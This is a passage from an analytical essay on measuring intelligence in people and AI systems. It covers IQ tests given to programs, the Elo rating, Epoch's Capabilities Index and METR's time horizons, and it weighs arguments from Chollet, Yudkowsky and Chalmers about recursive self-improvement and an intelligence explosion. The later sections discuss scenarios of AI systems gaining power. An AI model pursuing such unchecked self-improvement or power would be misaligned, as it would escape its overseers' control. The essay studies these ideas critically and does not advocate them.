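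These rules could bias the small sample towards men who started work late. Some of the men took the military test between 1971 and 1977, so they were in their thirties by 1991, yet the study counts them as joining the labour force that year or later. They may have spent a long time at university or abroad. Doctors and academics are very able and earn good but rarely enormous salaries. If the sample has too many of them and too few businessmen who started work at 22, average ability would be unusually high around the 90th percentile of earnings and would rise little after that. This is speculation, because the effect depends on how the registers define joining the labour force.

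Terviö found that requiring a complete 11-year record made little difference in Finland, but he didn't select men by when they started work. Researchers with access to the Swedish registers could check the effect of that selection by dropping the rule about entry dates and ranking all tested men of the same birth years by earnings, as Terviö did. Terviö and Bratsberg have put the replication package for their Finnish and Norwegian analysis online.

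## Measuring artificial agents and people on one scale

A Swedish conscript's test score ranks him among other Swedish men of about his age. A computer program can answer the same questions, but there is no natural group of programs to rank it against. Researchers who want to compare people with artificial agents can give the agents a human test anyway, or look for a scale that doesn't depend on ranks.

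### When a machine takes an IQ test

In 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have experts develop a set of intelligence tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that an undergraduate project had already come close to meeting it in 2003.

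The student's program had only about 960 lines of code and could answer two kinds of question. It continued series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 by trying a few standard rules, and it added letters to the start or end of words using a list of 25,143 words. On all other questions it scored as a random guesser would. It still beat the human average of 100 on some tests.

This doesn't mean that the program was as intelligent as an average person. A person who can continue a number series can nearly always follow a conversation and learn a new game too, so IQ tests don't need to include those abilities. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that testers take many such abilities for granted in people but can't assume them in a machine.

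A machine also has no norm group of its own. Human norms can show that a program gets as many answers right as the best 2 percent of 30-year-olds. But nobody can draw a representative sample of machines, because programmers can change the average at any time by writing more programs. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models (the programs behind chatbots), finds that the right comparison group for them is still undefined. Researchers report raw scores without context, borrow human norms, or compare whichever models they have. Rewording a model's instructions can also give it a very different profile.

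The total score is a further problem. Among people, the subtests of the Wechsler test go together closely enough for their sum to give a rough estimate of g. Suppose a program gets the highest scaled score, 19, on five of the seven subtests and the lowest, 1, on the other two. Its total is 97, which corresponds to an IQ of about 125. A person can get the same IQ by scoring about 14 on everything. Since practically no human has the program's profile, what psychologists know about people with an IQ of 125 tells them little about the program. (Bostrom's imagined AI with an IQ of 6,455 is an extreme case.)

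Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines have a g factor. A short program can solve number series, which reflect g strongly in people. Computers of the time could not read the distorted letters that websites used to check that a visitor was human, though that task probably has little to do with g.

In *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI measurement, Lewis (2026) notes that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. But these models came out over several years, and newer ones are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 6 to 16 because both increase with age. A common factor among language models may therefore be quite different from g in people.

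Language models may also have seen the questions before, because companies train them on a large part of the public internet, including IQ puzzles and their solutions. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and can work out 60 percent of the rest, it will score 80 percent rather than 60. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the model's score drops.

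### Rewards in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence without reference to people. They consider an agent that acts in an environment, such as a maze, a game or a market, and receives rewards there. An intelligent agent earns high rewards in many different environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

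Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Earning 0.8 in an environment with a complexity of 3 bits adds 0.8 ÷ 8, or 0.1, to an agent's score. Earning 0.4 in one with a complexity of 5 bits adds 0.4 ÷ 32, or 0.0125.

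This scale measures weighted reward, and an agent scores zero if it never earns any reward. An agent with twice the score therefore earns twice the weighted reward. Calling it twice as intelligent requires accepting these rewards and weights as the definition of intelligence.

The weights are open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because an environment that takes 100 bits to describe counts about 10²⁷ times less than one that takes 10.

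The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so without an agreed language the formula doesn't even give a definite ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, while agent B earns 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y, and they do equally well everywhere else. A scores higher in a language where X has the shorter program, and B scores higher in one where Y does.

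Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes it hard to build a practical test.

An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, applies a similar idea on a small scale. It asks people to complete series and grades each question by the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series, so the unit of difficulty doesn't depend on who takes the test. The questions range from 7 to 14 instructions, because shorter ones looked trivial and longer ones were very hard for people. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But the 960-line program did slightly better than people on the C-test too, so a mathematical unit of difficulty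 didn't prevent a simple program from outscoring people.

### Chess ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent, so she should score ten points for every one her opponent scores. With a rating lead of 120 points, the ratio is about two to one.

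The formula is essentially the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question, so here too one can divide strengths instead of subtracting ratings:

| Rating | Strength, if a rating of 2,000 counts as 1 | Expected score against a player rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 2,800 | 100 | 99% |

These players are equally spaced in rating points, but the second gap in strength is ten times as large as the first. Ratings have no true zero, since adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Lewis explains that strength does have a true zero, because a player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.

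People and programs can play chess against each other, so one scale can cover both. But the strongest programs would never lose to a person, even over thousands of games. Lewis doubts that this makes them thousands of times better at chess. He thinks they win partly by finding better moves, but mostly by avoiding the clear mistakes that people make. Games between top programs also tend to end in draws, so tournament organisers start them from positions that favour one side. The results then depend on skill at attacking or defending such positions, which may not be quite the same as skill at ordinary chess.

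An Elo rating measures how likely a player is to win, which is most of what people mean by being good at chess. For other abilities, the chance of winning can be very different from what people mean by being good. Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The first has 1.5 times as many right answers. If each question counts as an opponent, her odds of winning are 3 to 2 and his are 2 to 3, so her strength, measured by those odds, is 2.25 times his. Lewis points out that neither figure measures how much better she is at maths.

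### Difficulty levels

Researchers could also grade tasks by how many people can do them. One adult in ten might manage a level 1 task, one in 100 a level 2 task, and so on. A machine that can do level 3 tasks would then be doing what only one adult in 1,000 can. This wouldn't require a norm group of machines. Each ability could also have its own levels, so a machine's weaknesses would still show.

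The levels would still measure rarity, as IQ does, so they need not be equal steps in ability. Because there are only about 8 billion people, the scale would also end near level 10, and a task that nobody can do would have no level.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead aims for levels of difficulty and ability that are "not specific to any population". It provides 18 written rubrics for abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and natural science. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of these rubrics, the language model GPT-4o rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5. Researchers can then compare a question's demands with a system's abilities to predict whether the system will answer correctly.

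Predictions about new questions are a good check on the levels, because badly chosen levels would lead to bad predictions. But good predictions don't show that the levels are evenly spaced. As with the Rasch model, researchers could stretch parts of the scale and adjust the formula without changing any prediction.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a language model's scores on many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to test AI, into one number. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the index, compares this number to an IQ score. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to its overview page, but most models have scores on only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which relies on overlaps between the benchmarks used to test different models. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark,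 and B and C have scores on another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

The formula is an item response model:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model. The slope, which the Rasch model doesn't have, reflects how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together.

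Like IQ, the index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. Lewis mentions that GPT-5 originally had a score of 2.7, before Epoch changed the scale. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has 167. That is 11 percent more than GPT-5's 150, but it doesn't mean that Astra is 11 percent more intelligent:

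| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Increase from GPT-5 to Astra | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 130 | 150 | 167 | 11% | 0.85 times as large |
| Index minus 100 | 30 | 50 | 67 | 34% | 0.85 times as large |
| Scale that doubles with every five index points | 1 | 16 | 169 | 956% | 10 times as large |

The percentage depends on where Epoch puts the zero. The last column is the same in the first two rows. It shows Astra's lead over GPT-5 as 85 percent of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparison that is meaningful only if index points are equally spaced. Epoch AI says that they are, and that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. The third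 row uses that doubling as its unit, and on that scale Astra's lead is far larger than GPT-5's.

Lewis objects that the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, just as the spacing of IQ points comes from the normal curve. Other curves could fit the benchmark results equally well and would space the models differently. He thinks this matters mainly for small differences between models, because their index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks.

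Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose AI progress slowed while developers wrote benchmarks that separated models over a narrower and narrower range of ability. Small improvements would then raise scores as much as large ones used to. The formula can allow for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but this assumes that the curve has the same basic shape on every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

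Claims about the speed of progress depend heavily on the spacing between scores. In November 2026 the research organisation METR reported on AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the scale itself. Suppose a company's best model goes from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 159 in the next, so that progress appears 1.9 times as fast in the second year. Changing the top model's label from 159 to 150 would keep the models in the same order but remove the acceleration.

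Putting people on the index is even harder. Most people can easily solve simple visual puzzles that language models failed for years, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that the same models answered well. On a single scale, the more capable of the two has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so one number for the person and one for the model cannot reproduce both results. Researchers can instead give each several scores, one for each kind of ability, but then there is no single distance between a person and a model.

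### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI ability in a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems and calculates how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29 percent of the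 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.

The standard curve is

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where P is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, a reflects the AI's ability, and b measures how quickly success falls on longer tasks. At a 50 percent chance, the left side is zero, so

time horizon = 2^(a ÷ b)

If b is 0.6 and a is 3.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. If a is 4.2 for a better model, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Equal increases in a multiply the horizon by the same factor.

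Hours have a true zero and equal units, so a horizon of four hours really is twice as long as one of two hours. But this compares the lengths of tasks, and nobody has shown that a task twice as long requires twice the ability. Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates:

| | Start | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
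|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Hours added since the last column | | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Doublings since the last column | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same growth is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in doublings, so the exponential curve alone doesn't show that AI ability is accelerating.

Lewis shows why it is odd to treat hours as amounts of ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of about twelve. If hours were amounts of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suspects that horizons grow exponentially because a moderately harder task can take a person many times as long.

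Doublings aren't equal steps either, according to Nguyen and Fithian. They used METR's data to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that every doubling in length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale is an item response scale, and one could stretch it too. But the main finding would largely hold, because it means that AI systems succeed about as often on 30-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones.

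The horizon also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models hadn't changed. The earlier margins of error were wide enough to include most of the new estimates.

Whether a model can write out its reasoning before answering matters even more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without this step on a different set of tasks, and found that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes. Anyone who quotes a horizon in hours therefore has to say which tasks it covers and what the AI was allowed to do.

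METR warns against reading the horizon as a general comparison with people. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and horizons in other fields may be many times longer or shorter. The people it times also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Even within METR's tasks, a horizon is only an average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

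Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR measured a different set of tasks, so this doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat them as measurements of AI ability in general.

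### Running out of hard tasks again

A set of tasks can measure time horizons only up to a certain length. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. If an AI completes nearly all the longest tasks, its results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. A perfect score on an IQ test presents the same problem.

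The uncertainty was already large before that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus, points out that the ceiling applied to the 50 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. Models still failed often enough that METR could measure the 80 percent horizon. Testers can use that measure to track progress for longer, but models that keep improving will reach its ceiling too.

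Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. A task that takes a skilled person one working month takes about 160 hours. Four attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work, and more if some attempts failed.

METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, for which it estimated how long people would take, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the systems graded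 philosophical arguments worse than people did. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but people have to judge the results, and judging one design more useful than another only ranks them.

Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks for the same reason. It says models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years.

Head-to-head games and harder benchmarks can still rank AI systems after the systems surpass everyone at a given kind of work. A time horizon can't rank them on tasks that no person can complete, because those tasks have no human completion time.

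## Arguments from human IQ to the power of superhuman intelligence

Writers on AI have used the lives of very intelligent people to make opposite predictions about superhuman AI. Some expect it to gain little power from its intelligence, because people with very high IQs seem to gain little from theirs. Others expect it to be enormously powerful, because achievement keeps rising with ability.

The AI researcher François Chollet made the sceptical case in a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion is impossible. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design better ones in turn.) MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point. Chollet argued that if brains alone decided what people can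 do, those with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he doubted that a superhuman brain in a human body would develop greater capabilities than a smart person today. With numbers added, the argument is:

1. People with an IQ of 170 achieve little more than people with an IQ of 130.
2. A superhuman AI would be further along the same line.
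3. Its extra intelligence would therefore bring it little.

The opposite argument starts from the studies of gifted children:

1. Even within the top 1 percent, people with higher ability achieve more.
2. A superhuman AI would be further along the same line.
3. Its extra intelligence would therefore bring it far greater power.

There is no good data on people with an IQ of 170, because no researcher has followed a representative group of them. On the modern scale, one person in 650,000 scores that high, or about 12,000 people worldwide. The closest evidence comes from the 1-in-10,000 group in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, who earned doctorates at a higher rate than the rest of the top 1 percent, which counts against Chollet's argument.

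The fact that people with an IQ of 170 don't run the world is also weak evidence that high intelligence doesn't help people gain power. Suppose 2,000 of the 8 billion people alive today will lead a national government at some point, which is one in 4 million. If the 12,000 people with an IQ of 170 were 100 times as likely as others to do so, we should still expect only 0.3 leaders among them.

The claim that achievement keeps rising with IQ is better supported, but only up to about the top 1 in 10,000 people, and the support is stronger for doctorates and patents than for power over other people.

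Both arguments then extend a curve far past its data. The table shows three hypothetical curves that are nearly the same for almost everyone who has ever lived. For the sake of the example, it treats standard deviations as equal steps in ability.

| Standard deviations above average | Outcome if returns diminish | If they are constant | If they increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (IQ 130) | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
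| 4 (IQ 160) | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | 29 | 100 | 811 |

(With x as the number of standard deviations, the first curve is 30(1 − e^(−x/30)) and the last is 30(e^(x/30) − 1).) A comment in the online discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* points out that returns could look constant within the human range but increase or diminish beyond it. Without a unit of ability, stretching the scale could turn any of these columns into any other.

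### How different people are from one another

The two arguments also share the claim that a superhuman AI would be further along the line that runs from an IQ of 130 to one of 170. Yudkowsky rejects this claim because he thinks all human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, like cars of one model with slightly different engines.

His reason comes from genetics. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 (2¹⁰) would have all ten. The ability would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour the separate genes, so it would hardly ever evolve. Complex abilities that did evolve must therefore be present in nearly everyone. On this view, Einstein had the same mental machinery as other people, but his worked unusually well.

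Yudkowsky concludes that differences between people don't limit what other mind designs could do. He points out that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and that it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide, at least compared with everything below it. In a 1957 study, the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students, a third of the participants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, similarly objects to a well-known drawing that puts a "village idiot" right next to Einstein and a chimpanzee far behind both.

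AI Impacts also measures the human range by the time AI research took to cross it, which at least has a natural unit. Chess programs took about 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300, the level of a weak club player, to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the human range. These figures come mainly from board games, and the progress was partly due to decades of improvement in computer hardware.

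Yudkowsky gives a very different figure for Go, three days. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with no record of human games and played far better than any person after practicing against itself for that long. Both figures can be right, because the earlier one is the time researchers took to find a method and Yudkowsky's is the time the finished program took to learn. Someone who wants to know how quickly AI will pass human level needs the research time, since nobody had a program like AlphaGo Zero until the research was done.

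In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace explains why the similarity of human brains doesn't make the range of human intelligence easy to cross. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An engineer whose first car is nearly as fast as the slowest of these shouldn't expect to reach the top speed soon. A slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while designing a rocket car from scratch could take two centuries. Likewise, much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations that damage a shared design. Such differences would exist however hard it was to improve the design.

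Grace was arguing against people who expect AI to quickly surpass human level, but her argument also weakens Chollet's. If a person with an IQ of 170 mostly has fewer faults than a person with an IQ of 130, comparing them shows how much removing faults helps. Perfect maintenance may add little to the speed of a car that already runs well, but that doesn't limit how fast next year's model can be. The same reasoning undermines the optimistic argument, since large gains from removing faults wouldn't show that a new design brings large gains either.

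The comparison between humans and chimpanzees combines the effect of better brains with the effect of civilisation. Humans reached the Moon with the help of writing, factories and several centuries of physics. Chollet's main point was that human problem-solving depends mostly on this shared inheritance, and that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". Better brains made civilisation possible, but we can't infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees how much one better brain contributes.

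A more basic objection is that minds may not fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking all intelligent beings this way. It predicts that even the most capable AI systems will fail at some tasks that look obvious to people, and argues that such failures don't prove a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If this is right, a superhuman AI would not differ from a person with an IQ of 170 in the way that person differs from someone with an IQ of 130.

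### Speed, copies and memory

People 40 IQ points apart are alike in many other ways. Their brains usually differ in volume by less than a factor of two, their neurons fire at about the same speed, and each has one body and a few decades to work. These things are almost constant across the people in any study of high IQ, so the study can't show what would happen if they changed a lot.

The number of AI systems, their speed and their memory can change enormously. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of one model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as many hours of thinking in a year as about 44 million people with full-time jobs. Yudkowsky points out that a computer can copy what another computer has learned, while every newborn human has to start learning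 from scratch.

Speed, copies and memory have natural units, so a claim about diminishing returns to them has a definite meaning. Yudkowsky, who expects a great deal from superhuman AI, assumes that returns to speed diminish. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast, which is about 1.5 times the progress for each doubling of thinking speed. He also guesses that making the computers 1,000 times faster, without changing the researchers, would speed up progress at most fivefold. One could check these guesses, unlike a guess about IQ 1,000.

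Extra copies may add even less. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that human minds combine badly because speech conveys information so slowly. Computers can exchange information much faster, which might help, but part of the difficulty in agreeing on the best move is judging whose idea is right.

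Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes an argument in which speed alone leads to an explosion. Suppose computer designers need two years of thinking time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs that run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. Since

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

there would be infinitely many doublings within four years, if physics allowed it. The argument doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence. It does assume that better computers require nothing except thought. If each generation also needed six months to build, no doubling could ever take less than six months, and speed would still grow very fast but would not become infinite in four years.

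### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers, a philosopher, treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it is faster. His main argument is a careful version of one by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are. Because it is more intelligent, it can design a better machine than people can, so it designs one more intelligent than itself. That machine does the same, and the process eventually produces a superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

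David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many machines are built.

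"Ten percent more intelligent" has a meaning only if intelligence has a ratio scale. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure gives a number to every possible system, and he admits that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another. The table shows one series of machines on three scales that all put them in the same order:

| | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
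|---|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st machine | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2nd machine | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3rd machine | 8 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 10th machine | 1,024 | 11 | 1.999 |

If superintelligence means at least 100 times human intelligence, the first superintelligent machine is the seventh on scale A and the 99th on scale B. No machine is superintelligent on scale C, because none can reach twice the human score.

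Chalmers replies that only measures close to our intuitive idea of intelligence matter. This probably rules out scale C if the tenth machine can do things no human could imagine. But then we are judging the machine by what it can do, and the numbers on the scale add no information.

Chalmers's second version drops the word "intelligence". It assumes that for some ability G, such as programming, an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes that some other ability H that people care about, such as solving scientific problems, can reach any level if G is high enough. Both G and H would then explode. This version is an improvement because one can pick a G with a natural unit and check whether the first assumption holds. The link between G and H is harder to check, and Chalmers acknowledges that abilities which go together in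 people need not go together in artificial systems.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines will choose to stop the process. He again bases his optimism on a comparison between people, writing that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But intelligence has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say how small that difference is.

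Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also treats the return on reinvested thinking as the key issue, and looks for evidence in evolution. A large brain needs a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection should enlarge brains only until the drawbacks of one more cubic centimetre equal the benefits. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for several million years, so he infers that the benefit of each extra cubic centimetre was rising, presumably because the brain was also becoming better organised. Volume has a proper unit, so the claim is meaningful. But the drawbacks may have shrunk instead, for instance because cooked food made a large brain easier to feed. The benefit is also measured in surviving children, which isn't the return an AI's designers have in mind.

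### Limits that have nothing to do with IQ

Some of the best reasons to expect diminishing returns don't rely on human test scores. Amodei, who expects AI to transform medicine, proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists study the returns to labour or land. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit what plentiful intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, the need for people's consent, and the laws of physics.

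Predictability is the clearest example of a limit. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, forecasting one more day ahead requires measurements that are twice as accurate, and measurements a million times as accurate add only about 20 days. Better reasoning can't extend the forecast further if the measurements don't contain the necessary information.

The speed of the outside world matters in much of science. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which four go on thinking and six on experiments and trials. An infinitely fast thinker would need six years. If a share s of the work can be sped up by a factor of p, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole project goes

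1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ p)

times as fast:

| | 40% of the work sped up | 90% of the work sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.7 | 9.9 |

Returns diminish steeply down each column, and because everything here is measured in years, relabelling the scale can't remove that pattern. Jones (2025) builds a fuller model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* from the same factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. In the simple version, an AI that could do more kinds of work would help far more than one that did the same work faster.

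The best answer to the bottleneck argument is that intelligence can change the share. A better scientist may replace ten experiments with one decisive one, and the drug's six years might become two. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He notes that the gene-editing method CRISPR came some 25 years after biologists first found the bacterial system behind it. CRISPR is a good example of an idea people could have had sooner, though such examples are easy to pick in hindsight.

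Critics have attacked Amodei's position from both sides. *The engineer as magus* cites work by Ramani and Wang that gives reasons to doubt that AI can get around the bottlenecks. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that he describes faster versions of top human experts and gives no reason why AI should stop there. In a footnote, Amodei writes that AI will probably help create better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effects.

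*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limits leave room for a machine to do far better. They expect trained people to forecast elections, for instance, nearly as well as possible, because so much depends on chance.

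Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, a small advantage can add up to a large gain when someone uses it many times. A gambler with a 52 percent chance of winning each even-money bet of one euro will be about 400 euros ahead on average after 10,000 bets, and will almost certainly not have lost money. An AI that works in many places at once could use a small advantage far more often than any person. Whether this amounts to power depends on how much people let it risk, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction.

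In 2026 Chollet suggested a different limit, comparing intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which can improve only until the ball is a perfect sphere. He thinks of intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill, and efficiency has a maximum. But small improvements near the maximum can still have large effects. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it in 37 percent of attempts.

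Another argument for limits is that good ideas become harder to find. The philosopher Thorstad gives this as one reason against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will bring a sharp break in human history. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement in AI makes the next one harder.

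But chips kept improving during that period because the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for the difficulty. AI could increase research effort much faster than universities can train people. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the problems get harder, which economists have begun to measure.

### Returns to AI capability in AI research

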